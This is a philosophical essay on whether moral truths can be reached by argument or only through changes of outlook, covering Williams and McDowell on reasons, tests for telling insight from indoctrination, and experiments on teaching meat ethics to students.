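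The difficult case is the one where the husband has no relevant motivation at all. As Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Williams has to concede that this man has no reason to be nice to his wife. Williams can still say that the man is cruel, that his wife has every reason to leave him, and that their friends have every reason to help her. He can also explain why it may be worth telling a husband that he has a reason. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, describes Williams's suggestion that saying this can make it true. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, hearing what the speaker expects of him may give him the motivation he lacked. But this works only if he wants someone's respect, so it cannot help when he has no relevant motivation.

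McDowell can say that the husband has had a reason to treat his wife well all along, because she is miserable and he is the cause, but that his upbringing has left him unable to see her misery as a reason. If he changed, he would say that he had been blind to this reason, not that he had just acquired it. People who have changed in this way do tend to talk like this, which is some evidence for McDowell. Williams can reply that the husband would be judging his past by his new motivations, and that people who have joined a sect also say they used to be blind.

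Both accounts imply that nobody can argue the husband into kindness if he has no motivation to start from, and that only something like a conversion will change him. They differ on whether he is failing to respond to a reason in the meantime. It seems obvious to many people that he is. Williams can explain some of this reaction, because we have plenty of other criticisms of the husband and may confuse them with the claim that he has a reason. But calling him cruel seems to imply that he should stop, and it is odd to add that there is no reason for him to do so.

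Kate Manne defends Williams's side with a newer argument, which Brunero examines. She suggests that a reason for someone is a consideration that an ideal adviser would offer while reasoning *with* them. If the adviser knows that the husband will never accept a consideration, pressing it on him would be trying to manage him rather than reason with him. One might object that a claim can be true even if it is useless to say it, but Manne denies that the truth of claims about reasons is separate from their use in this way.

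Brunero answers that people also reason *about* one another. Two friends can list the points for and against a third friend attending a particular university without asking which points would persuade him. These points look like reasons, and the husband's neighbours could draw up a similar list about his marriage. Brunero also considers a person so brainwashed that no adviser could get them to accept the evidence on some subject. This person still seems to have a reason to believe what the evidence supports, and what is wrong with them is that they are insensitive to it. If so, it is hard to see why the husband could not also have a reason to act and be insensitive to it.

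### Which premises are weakest?

Other philosophers have attacked parts of the argument that McDowell's reply leaves alone. Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, objects to premise 2. She thinks it is probably false if it means that only a motivation the action serves can explain what someone does. A man who packs a lunch every evening may pack one out of habit even when he is due to eat in a restaurant the next day. A voter may be swayed by a candidate's powerful personality without wanting the candidate to have the job. Both act intentionally, and we can explain what they do, but their actions don't serve anything they want. Cohon also complains that Williams takes for granted a large part of what he is trying to prove when he assumes that an external reason could not explain an action by itself.

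Her second complaint is stronger. A habit can explain an action without being a reason for it, so we learn little from the packed lunch about how an external reason might work. Williams could also count the voter's reaction to the candidate as part of the voter's motivation.

This last reply creates a problem, which Finlay (2009) describes in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*. If a person's motivations include only desires and similar states, Williams is assuming without argument that beliefs alone can never move anyone, which many philosophers deny. If they include every disposition to be moved by anything, premise 2 is trivially true, but then insisting that all reasons must connect with a person's motivations is just denying that there are external reasons.

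According to Finlay, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *External Reasons* (2008) that Williams's case rests on deliberation about means to ends and assumes a disputed view of what it is to be rational. They also criticise him for ignoring Thomas Nagel, who had argued nine years before Williams's paper that people can be moved by recognising a reason, without any prior desire. This kind of criticism threatens premise 6, because if being rational includes caring about other people's suffering, someone who doesn't care could come to care by becoming more rational. Smith's hope that all rational people would end up with some of the same desires depends on a similar idea.

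Williams could accept more of this than his critics expected. According to Finlay, he later said that he had no basic disagreement with Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant who thinks that reason itself may be able to motivate people. If every agent has a capacity for reasoning that, used properly, would lead them to care about others, then everyone has an *internal* reason to do so. Williams's thesis therefore allows universal moral reasons as long as correct deliberation could reach them, but he doubted that deliberation would reach the same place from every starting point.

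Brunero thinks that even premise 1 is false. In an example he takes from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves surprise parties but can't stand them when someone has spoiled the surprise. If his friends are hiding in the living room, he seems to have a reason to go in. But he can't act for that reason, because the reason disappears once he learns of it. Defenders of Williams reply that the party gives Nate a reason to be glad if he goes in, but not a reason to go in. They add that if he did have a reason to go in, he could do what he ought to do only by accident. Brunero answers that Nate plainly ought to go in, and that people often do the right thing by accident. For example, someone offered a drink containing an undetectable poison will avoid it only by luck.

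Brunero's defence of the example is convincing, but it gives McDowell little support. Nate has a reason to enter the room because he enjoys surprises. If he hated all parties, the friends behind the sofa would give him no reason to go in. So the case shows that people can have reasons they could never act on, but not that they can have reasons unconnected with anything they care about.

### What Williams may have meant

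Finlay thinks that nearly everyone has misread the argument. He suggests that Williams was making a claim about what the word "reason" means. On this reading, to call something a reason for Owen to enlist is to say that it explains why he would be moved to enlist if he deliberated soundly, and that he could discover this explanation himself. Owen finds no evidence that family honour would move him in this way, so he has no grounds for concluding that it is a reason for him. Being disposed to act on whatever he believes to be a reason would not help, because he could then conclude with equal justification that anything at all was a reason.

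This reading makes the argument more coherent and explains why Williams keeps asking what Owen would come to believe. It also makes the argument depend more on its definition of a reason, which Finlay himself considers the weakest point. He suggests that a reason may instead explain why acting would be good in some respect. In the husband's case, his wife's misery explains very well why it would be good for him to stop, but not how he would behave after sound deliberation.

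Even if people's reasons depend on their motivations, Queloz argues, they need not consult those motivations whenever they decide what to do. Someone who thinks that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think this is true because of what he happens to want. If he added "and I desire equality" as a premise, he would misunderstand his own belief. Williams also disliked what he called moral self-indulgence, the habit of being moved by an image of oneself as generous or principled instead of by what other people need.

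Queloz answers that a person's motivations can be expressed in their reasoning without appearing in it. He compares them to the eyes, which make sight possible but do not appear in the visual field. On this view, Williams's thesis describes a person's reasons from outside and is not a rule for deciding what to do. We take this outside view, which Williams called the ethnographic stance, when we try to understand people whose values differ from ours. An anthropologist can learn to think like the people she lives with, and even make their judgements herself, without coming to share their reasons.

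If Queloz is right, McDowell cannot refute Williams by pointing out that moral reasons seem independent of what we want, because Williams would expect them to seem that way. But it remains unclear whether the husband has a reason to stop. He has one from within our own moral outlook but not from the ethnographic stance. A realist will want to know which view is true, and may not accept that the answer depends on the stance we take.

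### Knowing what is good without having a reason to pursue it

Williams's thesis does not imply that there are no moral truths. It could be true that the husband is cruel, whatever anyone thinks, even if he has no reason to stop. Philosophers who draw more drastic conclusions add the premise that moral obligations give reasons to everyone who has them. They can then conclude that the husband has no obligation to stop, or that ordinary moral talk rests on a mistake. Philippa Foot rejected this premise in 1972, arguing that people can have moral duties without reasons to fulfil them, though she later wondered why she had accepted this idea even for a short time.

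Reasons for believing something also differ from reasons for acting. Brunero mentions someone who doesn't want to find out how a film ends. If a reliable friend tells them that it ends tragically, they still have a reason to believe it. Similarly, if the husband's wife flinches when he comes in and his sister tells him that he is a bully, he has evidence that he is cruel, and not caring doesn't weaken it. A reasons-based view of moral *knowledge* could therefore survive even if Williams is right about reasons for action. The husband might learn by ordinary reasoning that he is cruel and correctly conclude that he has no reason to change.

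A follower of Murdoch will doubt that the husband could really understand what cruelty is and remain unmoved. Williams's ethnographic stance suggests that a person can understand a moral concept by temporarily adopting an outlook in imagination. That would be a smaller change than the transformation conception requires. But the husband would have to imagine his wife's fear from her side, and if he has no motivation to treat her better, he may have no motivation to try to imagine it.

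If McDowell is right, some people have reasons to act that they cannot discover by deliberating from what they now care about. This would support both the outlook claim and the insufficiency claim, but only for truths about reasons and only for people with the wrong starting point. A woman who grew up among considerate people may be able to work out by argument what the husband could learn only through a conversion.

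Believing in external reasons doesn't always support the transformation conception either. Parfit believed in them too, but thought people can recognise them simply by thinking about what suffering is like. His disagreement with McDowell bears more directly on how people come to know moral truths than McDowell's disagreement with Williams does. Parfit has to explain why an intelligent man can think clearly about his wife's suffering and see no reason to end it. McDowell can explain this by the man's upbringing, but he still has to show that the man is missing something. Even then, the man might trust his sister, as Eleanor trusts her friend, and so come to know that he has a reason to stop. But he would need the conversion to see for himself why it is a reason.

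## How can anyone tell moral insight from corruption or indoctrination?

If McDowell is right, a conversion can make people aware of reasons they had all along. Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born journalist, thought he was seeing the truth when he joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931. In his essay in *The God That Failed* (1949), he recalls that light seemed to pour in from every direction and the universe fell into place like a jigsaw puzzle. Soon afterwards he travelled through Ukraine during a famine and saw families in rags begging at railway stations. He accepted the explanation that they were enemies of the people and preferred begging to work, and he stayed in the party until 1938.

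Koestler's experience illustrates the main objection to the transformation conception. People who join cruel causes also report that they finally see clearly. If only someone with the new outlook can grasp the truths it reveals, only that person can judge whether the change was an improvement. But that judgment is circular, because they will judge the change by standards they acquired through it and will nearly always approve of it.

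A convert's sense of clarity does not help distinguish moral insight from corruption or indoctrination. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the American philosopher Agnes Callard adapts Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On this account, people who value something believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons, and tend to experience all this as warranted. A new value will therefore usually feel warranted, whether or not it is good. People also change for the worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war may leave some people kinder and more generous, and others harsher and more callous.

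A defender of the transformation conception can reply that every way of knowing is circular in this sense. We use our eyes to check our eyesight, and we can't assess our reasoning without reasoning. This is true, but eyesight can fail its own checks, as when a stick that looks bent in water looks straight once we take it out. To answer the objection, the defender needs checks that a change of outlook could fail, either before the person changes or afterwards.

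### Choosing a change in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, asks how anyone could rationally decide to have a first child. She starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person lists the possible outcomes of each option and estimates how likely and how good each outcome is. They multiply the two numbers for each outcome and add up the results to get the option's expected value, then choose the option with the highest expected value.

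One of Paul's examples is a diner choosing between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish. The diner has eaten good and bad seafood before, so they can put rough values on the outcomes. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | Decent meal | 1 | 6 | 6 |
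| Seafood | Delicious meal | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Seafood | Chewy, fishy meal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Have a child | You are glad | 0.8 | ? | ? |
| Have a child | You are sorry | 0.2 | ? | ? |

The seafood has an expected value of 5, so the diner should order the steak. The last two rows give no total, even though they include probabilities.

Paul explains the gaps with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour, but she will learn what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Until then, Paul argues, she can't know whether seeing red will thrill or terrify her, or how strongly. In the same way, people who have never had a child don't know what having one will be like for them. Writing "you are glad" in the table doesn't help, because they don't know what that gladness would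 be like or how intense. Rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also require values for the outcomes.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. In their example, it would be rational to look into a mystery box because everyone who looks enjoys it, even though nobody can describe what they see.

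Paul's second problem is harder to avoid in moral cases. Having a child may also change a person's preferences, so someone whose present preferences count against parenthood may come to value it because they have become a parent. Paul sets moral considerations aside, but the same thing can happen when a person's moral outlook changes. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

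The young Russian may know what it is like to be rich. He could fill in every entry in his table, and so could the older man he might become, but with opposite values. The younger man would call the change corruption, while the older man would probably call it growing up. Either man could use decision theory to calculate the result from his own values, but it would not determine whose values are correct.

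Testimony is also less useful here than it is with the mystery box. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell her it is the best thing ever. But if becoming a vampire makes people approve of being one, we should expect their enthusiasm whether or not the change is good.

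Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard objects that this gives no way of valuing one discovery above another. This is a serious fault when the change is moral, because curiosity about who they might become gives people as good a reason to join a militia as to join a monastery.

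A changed person may still have gained knowledge. Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians before becoming the apostle Paul, did not choose his conversion, so he did not need to calculate its value beforehand. But L. A. Paul's argument is a problem for anyone who says, "Change first, and then you will understand." Recruiters for every sect can say the same, and the listener cannot compare what they offer.

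### Learning to love music

Callard doubts that people usually face such a leap. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book of the same name, Thomason explains that future parents spend time with children, try to learn about parenthood and imagine having a family. When they finally say "let's go for it", they are already partway through the change. Callard calls this gradual process of coming to value something *aspiration*.

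Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love classical music but mostly finds it dull. The student promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of a symphony. She can't honestly say she is taking the class because the music is beautiful, since she barely hears its beauty yet. She isn't taking it for the chocolate either, since she could eat that at home.

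Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that the student has a *proleptic* reason, which is a reason to pursue a value that one grasps only in part and hopes to grasp better. Because she knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it, she can act rationally now while expecting to understand her reason better later.

Callard argues that proleptic reasons are not internal reasons in Williams's sense, because people who learn to value something new are not simply satisfying values they already had. Williams could answer that a student who wants to appreciate music already has an internal reason to attend. That seems right but incomplete, because she can't yet say what would satisfy her wish, and she expects to revise her idea of it as she learns from her teacher and listens to the music. Her change is easier to understand than a sudden conversion, even though she could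 not have deduced the beauty of a string quartet from what she cared about before.

In the review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson complains that Callard's aspirants seem to have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who come to love classical music probably liked some of it from the start. Murdoch's M fits Callard's account better than the bored student does. M already cares about being fair, suspects that her view of D is unfair, and looks again without knowing what a fair view would be.

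Indoctrination can begin in much the same way. A boy who hangs around a gang may sense that its older members understand something about loyalty that he doesn't, and work hard to become like them. In her chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, Callard argues that no one can aspire to be a gangster if being one has no value, because people cannot learn to see value that isn't there. If so, the boy is not aspiring, though he may believe he is. Callard explains how aspiration differs from corruption, but she doesn't give the boy a way to tell which is happening to him.

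One practical difference is how people respond to criticism. People who know they grasp a value only in part have reason to welcome criticism of how they understand it. Students would have good grounds for leaving a music teacher who called anyone who still disliked Wagner after a year a traitor. Koestler's party taught him to explain criticism away. Dismissing criticism in these ways is a useful warning sign, though not proof, since an open-minded group can also be wrong.

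### What a gain would look like

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks we can often judge a change in moral outlook after it has happened, without a standard that is neutral between all outlooks. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) he describes practical reasoning as "reasoning in transitions", in which we compare two positions by looking at the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if it resolves a contradiction or confusion in the first position, or acknowledges something important that the first position left out.

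Taylor gives a simple example in his essay *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. He then realises that love and resentment are compatible, and recognises that he loves her. Joe has good grounds for preferring his new view, because he would have to become confused again to return to the old one. A drug that made him feel certain of his love would not give him these grounds, because it would not remove the confusion.

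In *On Radical Moral Change*, Liberti describes how the philosopher Richard Dees applied Taylor's test to feminist consciousness-raising groups. Women in these groups discovered that others shared humiliations that each had thought were hers alone. Some had thought their home life cosy and came to see it as demeaning. Dees argues that their new view was better because it explained both what had seemed good about the old view and where that view had failed, while the old view could not explain why the new one made so much sense. Liberti finds his tone condescending, as if the women were children learning eye-opening ideas in a classroom, when they were supplying the evidence themselves.

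Koestler's conversion shows where the test falls short. During the Depression, farmers and traders destroyed food while millions went hungry, and Koestler found an explanation in communism. By Taylor's standard he had gained something. But he also learned from it to disregard the hungry people he saw in Ukraine. A change of outlook can remove one confusion and create a much worse oversight, so we have to consider everything the new outlook leads a person to ignore.

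People may also disagree about what counts as an oversight, because to overlook something is to miss something *important*. A loyal party member could have seen the same beggars as Koestler and called pity for them a distraction from ending poverty for good. Taylor's test works well if both sides care about what one of them has missed, but it is much weaker if they disagree about whether it matters.

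In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes what he calls an *epistemological crisis*, in which a whole way of interpreting the world breaks down. One of his examples is a man who believes he is a valued employee until his firm suddenly dismisses him. He no longer knows what his colleagues' friendly remarks meant, or which of his other beliefs he can trust. According to MacIntyre, the man resolves the crisis when he finds an account that explains both what happened and how he could have been so badly misled.

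MacIntyre later extended this idea to traditions of thought in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). A tradition in crisis needs new ideas that solve its outstanding problems, explain why it could not solve them before, and preserve some continuity with its central beliefs. Sometimes only a rival tradition can explain the failure. Members of the failing tradition may then have to admit, by their own standards, that the rival is better. This matters for the circularity objection because it means an outlook can fail a test its own adherents accept. Koestler broke with communism after the Moscow show trials and the arrest of people he knew. He could then explain why he had once found the party's answers convincing, whereas the party could explain his departure only by calling him a traitor.

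But an outlook may last a long time without such a crisis. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries, and many slave owners died without doubting that they had a right to own people. A bad explanation can also resolve a crisis. The dismissed employee may decide that his colleagues plotted against him for years. A plot would account for their friendliness, his dismissal and his earlier mistake, and he could treat anyone who disagreed as part of it. To show that he is wrong, we need independent evidence about his colleagues.

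### Judges who know both sides

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test that relies on experience instead of explanation. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, that one is the more desirable. He thought these judges would prefer pleasures that use our higher faculties. He says it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

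Applied to changes of outlook, this suggests that we should trust people who have lived with both. The suggestion has some merit, since a former member of a violent sect can usually describe what made it attractive, while current members may never have seriously considered leaving.

However, Mill designed the test for pleasures and told the judges to ignore any feeling of moral obligation. Two moral outlooks may differ mainly over what people are obliged to do, so judges who followed his instruction would have to ignore the main point in dispute. The test also gives the wrong result if a change alters the judges, as in Paul's example, where all the vampires were once human and prefer being vampires.

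Having once held a view also doesn't guarantee that someone still knows what it was like to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when ideological differences are very great, people may be unable to take up even their own former perspective. Parfit's Russian, for example, could remember the speeches he made at twenty without understanding why they moved him.

Finally, people change in both directions. Mill knew that some people with noble tastes later sink into idleness and selfishness. He answered that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they turned to the lower ones. This may be true, but it allows him to disqualify judges who disagree with him. The Russian's wife could likewise dismiss her husband's view by saying that he had lost the capacity for justice, and he could dismiss hers by saying that she had never acquired common sense.

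### Sympathy and principle

Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) shows why asking whether a change of outlook makes people more sympathetic is too simple a test. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. When Jim says he plans to free his children too, Huck is shocked that he would steal them from a man Huck doesn't even know. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two armed men question him, he can't go through with it and lies. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames himself for being weak.

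Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In October 1943, Himmler told SS generals that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that they had endured this and remained decent. He recognised that the killing was hard to bear, but he thought duty required his men to overcome their feelings. Sympathy conflicts with a terrible principle in both cases, but Huck protects Jim out of sympathy, while Himmler follows his principle and helps to murder millions.

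Bennett recommends that people revise their principles in the light of their sympathies, but he accepts that principles must sometimes overrule sympathy. For instance, a mother would be wrong to give in when her sick child clings to her and screams as she tries to hand him to the doctor. Bennett's method is close to reflective equilibrium and has the same weakness, because a person's principles and sympathies may both be bad. His third example is the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God would torment sinners for ever and apparently felt no pity that might have made him reconsider.

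People usually worry that converts mistake corruption for insight, but Huck makes the opposite mistake. He sees something true about Jim and is convinced that he himself is becoming wicked. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck does more than give way to pity, because during their time together he has come to see Jim as a person, even though he never concludes that slavery is wrong. If she is right, moral insight can feel like corruption to the person who has it.

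Himmler's speech is also evidence against using selflessness as the test. He said that his men had done their task out of love for their people, and he treated the strain as proof of their character. There was no doubt a good deal of vanity in this, but someone can set aside personal ambition and sacrifice their comfort for a monstrous cause.

Bennett admits that he cannot prove his own morality is better than Himmler's, and he relies on his readers to agree that Himmler's is bad. This is enough for his purpose of comparing sympathy with principle, but anyone who wants to answer the circularity objection has to say more.

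A religious conversion can leave a great wrong in place, as it did for John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He began to turn to God during a storm at sea in March 1748, but he kept working in the slave trade and commanded three slaving voyages between 1750 and 1754. In his journal for December 1752 he credits divine Providence with the discovery of a planned revolt, and records putting boys in thumbscrews to make them confess. He later wrote that he had never enjoyed sweeter communion with God than on his last two voyages to Africa. He gave up the sea in 1754 because of illness.

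Newton condemned the slave trade publicly only in 1788, in his pamphlet *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*. He says that he had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it, and that no friend ever suggested he should. He blames inattention and self-interest for people's failure to see the evil, and says that undeniable evidence had since made it plain.

One could object that Newton's first conversion was incomplete, since he later wrote that he had not been a believer in the full sense until long after the storm. But if people call a conversion complete only once it has produced the right moral views, they can't use its completeness to find out which views are right. On the deck of his ship, Newton prayed sincerely and felt God's presence intensely, yet he did not realize that he should free the people below.

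Newton's later change of view fits Taylor's and MacIntyre's standards well. He acknowledged something he had ignored and could explain why. He had known about the chains and the deaths all along, so he did not merely lack facts. Still, public argument against the slave trade seems to have done much to change his view of it, which his conversion had not.

### Epiphanies and self-discovery

Perhaps Newton's conversion was the wrong kind of experience, because it revealed nothing about the people he was trading. In *Epiphanies* (2022), Sophie Grace Chappell studies experiences in which the value of something strikes a person forcefully and seems to come from outside them. Liberti quotes her description of epiphanies as "sudden disclosures of value". Such experiences are common. A man who has never thought much about his father may watch him struggle with a shirt button and feel overwhelming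 tenderness. He doesn't infer that his father matters from anything else, and it would be strange to ask him for an argument.

This makes it plausible that people can learn about value directly from experience. But an experience can disclose only a value that exists, so calling it a disclosure already assumes that it is accurate. Someone in the crowd at a fascist rally may feel that the nation's greatness has been revealed to them. If we say that this only seems to be an epiphany, we need some other way to tell real epiphanies from false ones. Liberti describes a similar difficulty with the work of Kristján Kristjánsson. He counts an experience as an "epiphanic moral conversion" only if it leads to moral improvement, but, as she observes, people can judge the same conversion differently.

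The British philosopher John Cottingham, in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change*, suggests that converts also discover something about themselves. He defines conversion as a radical moral change that comes from a deep sense that one's life has failed to meet objective ethical demands. He compares it to psychoanalysis, in which patients stop deceiving themselves and admit what they have hidden. His main example is Saul of Tarsus, who as a young man looked after the coats of the people who stoned Stephen, the first Christian martyr. Cottingham conjectures that Saul repressed his horror and pity until they broke out in his collapse on the road to Damascus.

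If this is right, Saul's new outlook has some support from the old one, because on the road he stopped suppressing pity he already had. We could then ask of any convert whether the change released something they already felt or merely replaced it. This test would count against Himmler, who told his men to overcome their revulsion. But people also suppress feelings they would do better not to act on. Someone who joins a racist movement may truthfully say that he has finally admitted what he always felt about his neighbours. Cottingham's account of Saul is also a guess, since the Bible does not say what Saul felt while he watched Stephen die.

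Cottingham also considers the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost his Christian faith at about eighteen and felt that he had left childhood and entered the real world. Cottingham sees this as the reverse of a religious conversion, with a sense of freedom in place of a sense of demand. He declines to decide whether it is genuine moral growth or a fantasy in which human beings create their own values. Neither feeling can settle the question, since Himmler spoke of a demand and many women in consciousness-raising groups felt liberated.

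### Are these tests arguments?

Taylor's and MacIntyre's tests are the most useful, and applying them involves giving reasons. A friend who wants to help Joe can state his hidden assumption and show him that it is false. A critic of the slave trade can describe what happened on the ships and ask why its defenders had never mentioned it. Taylor considers this reasoning, though not deduction from first principles. Philosophers with a reasons-based view can therefore adopt both tests without changing their view.

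But these arguments usually assess a change that has already happened. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results. Similarly, M may need to overcome her jealousy before it occurs to her that D is spontaneous, and she can then ask whether that fits how D behaves. On this view, a change of outlook can be necessary for finding a moral truth, while argument helps to establish that it is true.

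A defender of the transformation conception who accepts this division must make a more modest claim about outlook, because an outsider who can recognise that a convert has made a gain already grasps part of what the convert has learned. Perhaps people need the new outlook to discover the truth or to understand it fully, but others can know from the outside that the convert is probably right. A defender who rejects all outside checks keeps the stronger claim but has no answer to the circularity objection.

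Philosophers with a reasons-based view also have to concede that a reader could follow every sentence of Newton's pamphlet and find no reason to change his mind if he didn't already see that the suffering of the people in chains matters.

We can use these standards to rank some conflicting conversions. Malcolm X joined the Nation of Islam in prison and accepted its teaching that white people are devils. Dees uses this as an example of a conversion so complete that nobody can assess it rationally, because the new values are part of the change. But Malcolm X changed his mind again in 1964, when he broke with the Nation and went on pilgrimage to Mecca. He ate and prayed with white Muslims who treated him as a brother, and he gave up the belief that all white people are evil. Both changes were sincere, but the second corrected a mistake in the first. His new view could account for the white Muslims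 he had met, which his earlier doctrine couldn't. It could also explain why the earlier doctrine had convinced him, since he had good reason to be angry about how white Americans treated Black people.

Comte-Sponville and a convert to Christianity are much harder to rank. Comte-Sponville may say that the convert cannot face a world without Providence, and the convert may say that Comte-Sponville wanted to escape demands he disliked. Each can explain the other's change as a mistake, and people who have held both views disagree about which is right. One of them may still be right, but neither can show it by appealing to how clearly they now see. It would help to find out whether there is anything they would both count as an oversight.

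Cruel causes are often easier to judge, because their members have to avoid listening to the people they harm. Koestler had to believe that the beggars were lying about why they were hungry. Himmler told his generals that they would never speak in public about what they had done. This test would not have persuaded a committed Nazi, who would deny that the testimony of Jews counted for anything. It can still help someone who is unsure about a movement they have joined, if they are willing to ask its victims what it has done to them.

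## What has changed people's moral views in experiments?

John Newton published his pamphlet against the slave trade forty years after his conversion. In that time his whole way of life changed and he got to know campaigners such as William Wilberforce, so nobody can say how much of his change of mind was due to argument. Experimenters can isolate the effect of an argument, a conversation or a meditation course somewhat better by giving it to some people and something else to similar people, then comparing what the two groups think or do.

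These experiments can show what changes people's views or conduct and how long the change lasts, but not whether their moral views have become more accurate. A recruiter for a violent sect could use the same method to find his most effective leaflet. Researchers also rarely measure a person's whole outlook. They usually record whether people agree with a sentence or do something specific, such as buy a vegetarian lunch. Someone might agree with the sentence without understanding much, or buy the lunch because a friend did. The results can still test the common suspicion that moral arguments change nobody's mind, or change minds but not conduct.

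### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel's (2013) review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found very little evidence on whether ethics teaching changes behaviour. Two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities suggested no overall effect. He later ran a larger test with Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet, who expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected the students to change their opinions but keep eating the same lunches.

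In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

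About a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Many students seem to have eaten a little less meat, and only one appears to have given it up. The effect did not fade over the several weeks the receipts covered.

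Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, but the study has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and most students did not pay with the cards that produced the receipts. A second measure showed no difference between the groups. Among the third of students who used a $10 voucher they were given for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group bought a vegetarian meal. All the teaching assistants for the classes on meat were vegetarians, so some students may have been copying a teacher they liked.

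In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate some of these influences. This time all 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, but only about half attended classes that began with the film. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of 226 students not taking the courses.

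| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical: before | After | Purchases containing meat: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 35% | 51% | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Article and discussion | 37% | 56% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Students not on the courses | not asked | not asked | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. It also made them no more willing to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. Of those who saw it, 36% made the pledge, compared with 41% of those who did not. The film may have had more effect on what students bought, but only 113 of them had usable receipts. Among those who did not see it, the fall in meat purchases was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only purchases of $4.99 or more. Students of meat-eating and vegetarian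 assistants reduced their meat purchases by similar amounts.

These studies are good evidence that reading and discussing an argument can change students' moral opinions, and fairly good evidence that it can change what they buy. They don't show that students bought less meat *because* they had accepted the conclusion. In the first study, students' opinions were only weakly related to their purchases. In the second, students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the rest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have found ham less appealing after the class. That would be a change in part of their outlook without any change in their beliefs about right and wrong.

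### How large are the effects, and do they last?

Other researchers have found both shorter and longer effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College in Los Angeles, in which economics students heard a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the year. But a later paper with data on more than 100,000 meals, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, 2023), reports a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal after three years. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on more data. However, some students may have eaten less meat for their health, so it is unclear how much moral reasons contributed.

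In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a French trial, some university students pledged to cut down on meat for a month, and others went on a waiting list. The students who pledged cut down more during the month. Three months later they were still eating less meat than at the start, but the students on the waiting list had cut down just as much. Without this comparison group, the researchers would probably have concluded that the pledge had a lasting effect.

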